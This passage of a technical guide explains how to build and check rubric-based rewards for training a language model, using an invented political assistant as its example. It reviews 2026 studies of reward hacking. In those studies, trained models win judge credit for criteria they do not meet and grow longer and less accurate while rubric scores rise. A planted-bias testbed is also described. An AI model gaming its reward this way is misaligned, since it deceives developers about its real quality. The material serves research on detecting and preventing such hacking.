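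Agreement needs checking too, because a score can favour the better of two responses for a bad reason. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the reasons language-model judges gave with reasons people had written for the same pairs. When the judges picked the right response, their reasons were flawed in 26% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a specialised 7-billion-parameter judge. With only two responses to choose from, a judge can easily be right by luck. The same mismatch was very rare in mathematics, where a wrong method seldom leads to the right answer.

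Those percentages are approximate because another model measured how closely the two sets of reasons matched, and it could count a sound reason as flawed if no person had mentioned it. On 49 hand-labelled examples, this method was right 92% of the time, compared with 73% when the same model was asked directly whether a reason was sound. Collecting people's own reasons is therefore worthwhile.

With a rubric, the developer can see which criterion decided each comparison. Suppose the rubric prefers a response because it is accurate, and people prefer the same response because the other one is condescending. The pair counts as agreement, but it is evidence that the rubric is missing a criterion. The developer should therefore also read a sample of the pairs on which the rubric and people agree.

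### When grading changes the criteria

Reading responses can change people's criteria for judging them. Shankar and colleagues called this criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). They studied nine practitioners using a tool for building automatic graders. The practitioners needed criteria to grade outputs, but grading helped them work out those criteria. Some criteria depended on which outputs they had seen.

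Shen and colleagues found that it helps to show a model sample responses before it writes a rubric. This finding doesn't concern people's changing views, but it also suggests that a list of criteria is probably unfinished until the people who wrote it have tried it on real responses.

For the political assistant, graders could score 50 responses, discuss the difficult ones, revise the definitions and score another 50. They would then rescore the first batch without seeing their old scores. If many scores change, the definitions are not yet stable and the graders need another round. The developer should also rescore older responses whenever a definition changes, because otherwise score changes caused by the new definition will look like changes in the model.

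Drift can also make criteria worse. If every sample opens with a disclaimer, graders may start to accept disclaimers as normal. Using samples from several models reduces this risk. The developer should also set aside some responses that nobody sees until the definitions have settled, because graders who helped revise a criterion are poor judges of whether it is clear.

### Drawing new criteria from pairs of responses

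Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, use a language model to look for missing criteria throughout training. At each step, the method does the following for every prompt:

1. It samples eight responses from the model in training and eight from a comparison model, which is either the starting model or the version from the previous step.
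2. Another language model, o3-mini, reads the responses in pairs. It lists differences that the rubric does not cover and turns them into new criteria with weights.
3. The method merges duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria.
4. The judge scores the responses on the old and new criteria together.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on everyday prompts and separately on expert science prompts. People had written the original criteria, about 10 per everyday prompt and 18 per expert prompt. The table shows how often each trained model's answers won in automated comparisons. The last column corrects for the tendency of longer answers to win.

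| Reward used in training | Everyday prompts | Expert prompts | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 39.0 | 31.9 | 30.0 | 28.2 |
| Human-written criteria | 62.2 | 51.8 | 46.4 | 28.0 |
| With fixed general criteria added | 59.1 | 53.3 | 44.4 | 30.3 |
| With criteria drawn from single responses | 64.9 | 57.1 | 48.1 | 29.4 |
| With criteria drawn from pairs, against the starting model | 67.6 | 61.0 | 54.0 | 31.5 |
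| With criteria drawn from pairs, against the previous step | 68.2 | 56.5 | 55.0 | 30.4 |

Pairs of responses worked better than single responses in nearly every comparison, probably because it is easier to notice how two responses differ than what one lacks. The improvement on AlpacaEval falls from 7.6 to 8.6 points to 2.4 to 3.5 after correcting for length, so longer answers seem to account for a good part of it. Many of the new criteria were for reproducible reasoning or practical advice. Others, such as one against "over-specification and over-enumeration", countered the rubric's own side effects.

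Rezaei and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for adding criteria. Suppose the reward people really want is a weighted sum of listed and unlisted criteria. Training on the listed ones pushes the model in a direction that differs from the ideal direction by at most:

error ≤ C × Σ |wᵢ|

The sum runs over the unlisted criteria, and C depends on how sensitive the model's outputs are to its parameters. Listing a missing criterion removes its weight from the sum. But the argument depends on people wanting each new criterion and on its weight being right. A criterion that nobody wants adds its own error.

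That assumption is a problem when stakeholders disagree about the target behaviour. The instructions told o3-mini to find ways in which one response is better than the other. If only one response takes a side on abortion, "takes a clear position" could become a reward criterion while stakeholders are still arguing about whether the assistant should take one. For the political assistant, it is safer to use the method only to suggest criteria. The developer can run it on pairs of responses from several models and from a short trial training run, then ask stakeholders about any new criterion that appears for many different prompts.

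### Scoring criteria that the reward leaves out

During training, the developer can score some criteria without rewarding them. In the medical experiments with ProRubric, scores on such held-out criteria revealed a loss that did not show up in the rewarded ones. The political assistant needs all four of its criteria in the reward, so the developer would hold out some of the specific items under them. For a question about the minimum wage, the reward might include "states what studies have found about job losses" and leave out "says how uncertain those findings are".

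If scores on the rewarded items rise while scores on the held-out items stay flat or fall, the model is probably learning to satisfy those particular items instead of becoming more accurate. The developer should then write new items and look at what the model does to satisfy the old ones. The same people usually write both sets and tend to overlook the same things in each, so the developer also needs judges who don't see the rubric.

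### When judges without a rubric prefer the untrained model

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separates two faults that would otherwise look alike. The judge may credit criteria that a response does not meet, or it may apply the rubric correctly while the rubric leaves out something important. The researchers tested for the first fault by changing the judges while keeping the same rubric, and for the second by removing the rubric while keeping the same strong judges.

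Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on 12,519 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science prompts. In each field, one run used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and the other used a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the results but was not used in training.

Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated the share of criteria newly credited by the training judge that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions. They gave credit when a response met only part of a requirement, when it only implied what was required, or when it made a related point instead of the required one.

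A better judge therefore fixed much of the first fault, but the second remained. In the medical run with the stronger judge, the panel of three models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% of prompts without it. The panel's average ratings without the rubric, on a scale of 1 to 7, show what had changed.

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model |
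|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely explanation is that listing what an answer should contain is easier than listing everything that could be wrong with it. In a sample of 500 rubrics, 90.2% of the weight rewarded a response for including something, while 8.6% depended on the response being correct or avoiding a fault. During training, the model met more of the criteria for inclusion (42.5%, up from 27.6%) and slightly fewer of the others (49.6%, down from 51.6%). Its answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. These are correlations, and the researchers did not test whether a more balanced rubric would have prevented the decline.

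The "rubric-free" judges still had some criteria, because their instructions listed five qualities, including conciseness, and emphasised factual errors. Judges with other instructions might have penalised the longer answers less. All the judges were language models, and each setting had only one training run. On HealthBench conversations, where more of the rubric's weight penalises faults, the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. The size of the reversal is therefore uncertain, but it was large enough in the main experiment that developers should test for it.

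If judges without a rubric start to prefer an earlier version of the political assistant, the developer should go back to the last version those judges liked and read the pairs of responses on which judgments with and without the rubric differ. People should judge some of these pairs themselves, since language models may share a bias towards a particular style. The developer can also count how much of the reward depends on including content, because accuracy items such as "mentions the main studies" can be met by adding text, whereas "No unrequested advocacy" penalises a fault.

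Mahmoud and colleagues also offer a cheaper warning that needs no outside judges. The model writes responses with the rubric in view, then calculates how probable those responses are with and without it:

Δ = average of log P(response given the prompt) − log P(response given the prompt and rubric)

The average is per token, the unit of text that the model predicts. Δ is normally negative and moves towards 0 as the model learns to write what it would write with the rubric, even when the rubric is absent. With the weak judge, Δ stopped improving within 100 steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked, while the training judge's scores kept rising. This makes Δ a useful signal for when to stop training. But Δ measures how well the model has learned the rubric, so it can't show that the rubric is incomplete. In the medical run with the stronger judge, Δ kept improving even though judges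 without a rubric ended up preferring the untrained model.

The developer can test the monitoring before relying on it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a testbed that plants known biases in a judge to study how a model learns to exploit them. In a short trial for the political assistant, the developer could secretly set the judge to give extra points for the phrase "experts agree". If the checks miss the spread of that phrase, they will probably miss subtler problems.

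### Dropping criteria at random

Three methods from the second half of 2026 make a rubric harder to exploit by changing how the reward uses it. Only the second method's completion step can respond to a concern that nobody listed.

The simplest comes from Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*. At each training step, the method removes a random share of the criteria for a prompt, keeps at least three, and scores all responses to that prompt on the criteria that remain. A trick that satisfies one criterion then earns nothing whenever that criterion is absent. If each criterion has the same chance f of removal, the expected advantage of a response over its rivals keeps the same proportions, but random variation is added:

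variance = f(1 − f) × Σ wₖ²δₖ²

Here δₖ is how far the response scores above or below the group's average on criterion k. The variation is largest for a response whose lead depends on one heavily weighted criterion, so such leads are a less reliable guide for training. The researchers consider this a motivation for the method but have not established that it is why the method works.

The experiments used Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the grader on separate benchmarks. For the largest model, removing about half the criteria (dropout) raised the average score late in training from 28.2 to 30.1 in medicine and from 50.4 to 57.4 in science. Removing 60% in medicine lowered it to 27.7. Scores still fell after an early peak, by 16.4 points in science with dropout and 21.5 without it, so dropout slowed the exploitation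 of the rubric but did not stop it.

The medical improvement could be due to chance. Two runs of the same medical setting with the 4-billion-parameter model scored 23.1 and 26.2, compared with 23.2 without dropout. The science improvement is more convincing because it is larger and dropout also helped the two smaller models.

Near-duplicate criteria make dropout less effective. If three criteria express the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of removal, the requirement is removed entirely only 12.5% of the time. Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and removes each group as a whole. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in the main comparisons, though in medicine ordinary dropout scored higher in the earlier pair of repeated runs.

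The political assistant has four criteria and a minimum of three, so the developer could drop only one at a time. Whenever that one was "no unrequested advocacy", electioneering would not be penalised. The developer should instead drop some of the specific items under each broad criterion, and never drop the guards.

### Balancing the dimensions and rewarding what is left over

A rising total score can hide a decline on one part of the rubric. In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) sorted the criteria for chat responses into five dimensions, including factual reliability and communication style. As the total rose during training, communication style stalled, and scores on criteria about conciseness fell steadily. Training had improved dimensions with many heavily weighted criteria at the expense of those with few.

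Their first repair standardises each dimension's scores separately across the responses to a prompt, then averages across dimensions with equal weight. The table shows average scores late in training for Qwen3-4B, with the better of two dropout rates for comparison.

| Reward used in training | Arena-Hard (chat) | ResearchQA | GPQA Diamond (science) | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rubric total | 67.4 | 79.6 | 40.7 | 53.8 |
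| Rubric Dropout | 69.5 | 81.8 | 45.0 | 55.5 |
| Balanced dimensions | 72.5 | 83.2 | 49.7 | 55.7 |

Balancing helped least in medicine, where the rubrics were already the most balanced. Averaging the dimensions without first standardising them scored 64.8 on Arena-Hard, worse than the ordinary total. For the political assistant, equal weights would override the ones stakeholders chose, so the developer should apply the stakeholders' weights after standardising. The method protects only the listed concerns from neglect and can't identify any that are missing.

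The second repair tries to fill gaps in the rubric. A separate reward model, trained on people's preferences, gives each response an overall score. The method predicts this score from the rubric dimensions and rewards what the prediction leaves over:

leftover = (p − Σ βd sd) / τ

Here p is the preference score, each sd is a standardised score on a rubric dimension, βd comes from a regression, and τ puts the result on a standard scale. This is residual analysis again, but it uses a reward model instead of people.

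The preference score alone reached 77.1 on Arena-Hard, well above the rubric's 67.4. Adding the two rewards reached 78.1, and using the leftover part reached 79.6. Most of the improvement over the rubric therefore came from the preference model, and only 1.5 points came from removing the overlap. The researchers tested this repair only on chat.

Adding the leftover score to the reward can let a missing concern, such as condescension, affect training without anyone having named it or agreed to it. The score may equally reward length, flattery or the political views of the people who supplied the preferences. When the target is contested, it is better to read the responses with the highest and lowest leftover scores than to add the score to the reward.

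### Leaving out criteria that the judge scores inconsistently

Yin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RAR²*, deal with criteria on which the judge keeps changing its mind. For each prompt, the judge marks 16 responses five times on every criterion. The method then estimates how much of the difference between the responses' average marks is real:

ρ = Kφ / (1 + (K − 1)φ)

K is the number of repeated marks, and φ is the correlation between two marks for the same response. With five marks, a φ of 0.3 gives a reliability of 0.68, and a φ of 0.1 gives 0.36. The method leaves out a criterion if the estimated probability that ρ is at least 0.5 is below 0.55. The remaining criteria keep their relative weights.

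Average scores across five test sets rose from 30.6 to 33.7 for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 43.9 to 47.5 for a 30-billion-parameter one, compared with a reward that averaged the same five marks but kept every criterion. Removing the same number of criteria at random lowered scores, so it matters which criteria are removed. The threshold also matters, because raising it from 0.55 to 0.70 removed 26% of the criteria on HealthBench and lowered the smaller model's score from 49.7 to 44.6, below the 46.2 it reached with no criteria removed.

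The best evidence for this method comes from experts who compared answers from the two smaller models without using the rubric or knowing which model wrote which answer. They preferred the model trained with the reliability check in 72 of 100 medical pairs, against 9 for the other model, and in 79 of 100 legal and financial pairs, against 18.

A judge can be consistent and still be wrong. When the researchers removed the randomness from the judge's answers, its marks became more stable but agreed with experts over 15% less. A judge that always mistakes a fair summary for advocacy would also pass the consistency check. And a judge may mark fair statement inconsistently because fairness is hard to judge, even though stakeholders consider it essential. The method lets a developer protect chosen criteria, and in the experiments it kept those with the largest weights. For the political assistant,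 the developer should keep all four criteria in the reward and, if one is unstable, improve its wording or the judge.

### An acceptance test for the political assistant

The developer should set the thresholds below before seeing any results, and someone who did not write the criteria should run the checks. The first five checks come before training and the last two during it.

| Check | It passes if | If it fails | Basis for the threshold |
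|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Among the 50 largest residuals in each stakeholder group, no unlisted reason appears more than five times | Ask why the reason matters and revise the list | Judgment |
| Overlap | Out of 20 edits that damage one criterion only, its score falls in at least 18 and no other score falls in more than two | Repair the judge, or merge criteria that mean the same | Judgment |
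| Independence | No response that nearly everyone calls worthless beats a sound one, and at least eight in ten stakeholders keep their trade-offs when the other criteria change | Redefine the criteria or add a gate | No worthless winners: follows from the purpose of the reward. Eight in ten: judgment |
| Weight stability | Moving any weight by six points leaves the winner unchanged in 90% of test pairs | Show stakeholders the pairs that change | Six points: evidence from one experiment on choosing flats. 90%: judgment |
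| Held-out agreement | On 300 new pairs per group, the score agrees with people at most five points less often than they agree with one another | Read the disagreements and collect new pairs | Sample size: arithmetic, since 300 pairs give a margin of about five points. Acceptable gap: judgment |
| Judge errors in training | A stronger panel rejects less than 30% of newly credited items | Replace the judge or rewrite the items | Evidence from medicine and science, where the stronger judge stayed at 15% to 28% |
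| Overall quality in training | People and judges without a rubric do not prefer the starting model in most pairs | Return to the last good version and look for missing criteria | Evidence that the reversal happens. Where to draw the line: judgment |

The invented assistant's criteria fail the independence check under a plain weighted sum, because the off-topic history of wage laws scores higher than the sound answer. They therefore need a gate on answering the question. Responses A and B are also evidence that the weights are unstable, since adding less than one point to the weight on advocacy changes which response scores higher. One such pair doesn't justify rejecting the weights, but stakeholders should see it.

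Fixing one problem in the list of criteria can make it fail a check it passed before, so the developer needs to repeat all five pre-training checks after each fix. For example, adding a criterion for condescension reduces the weights of the other criteria, and the new criterion may overlap with the one for fair statement. The held-out agreement check needs new pairs each time, because the developer has already used the old ones to improve the list.
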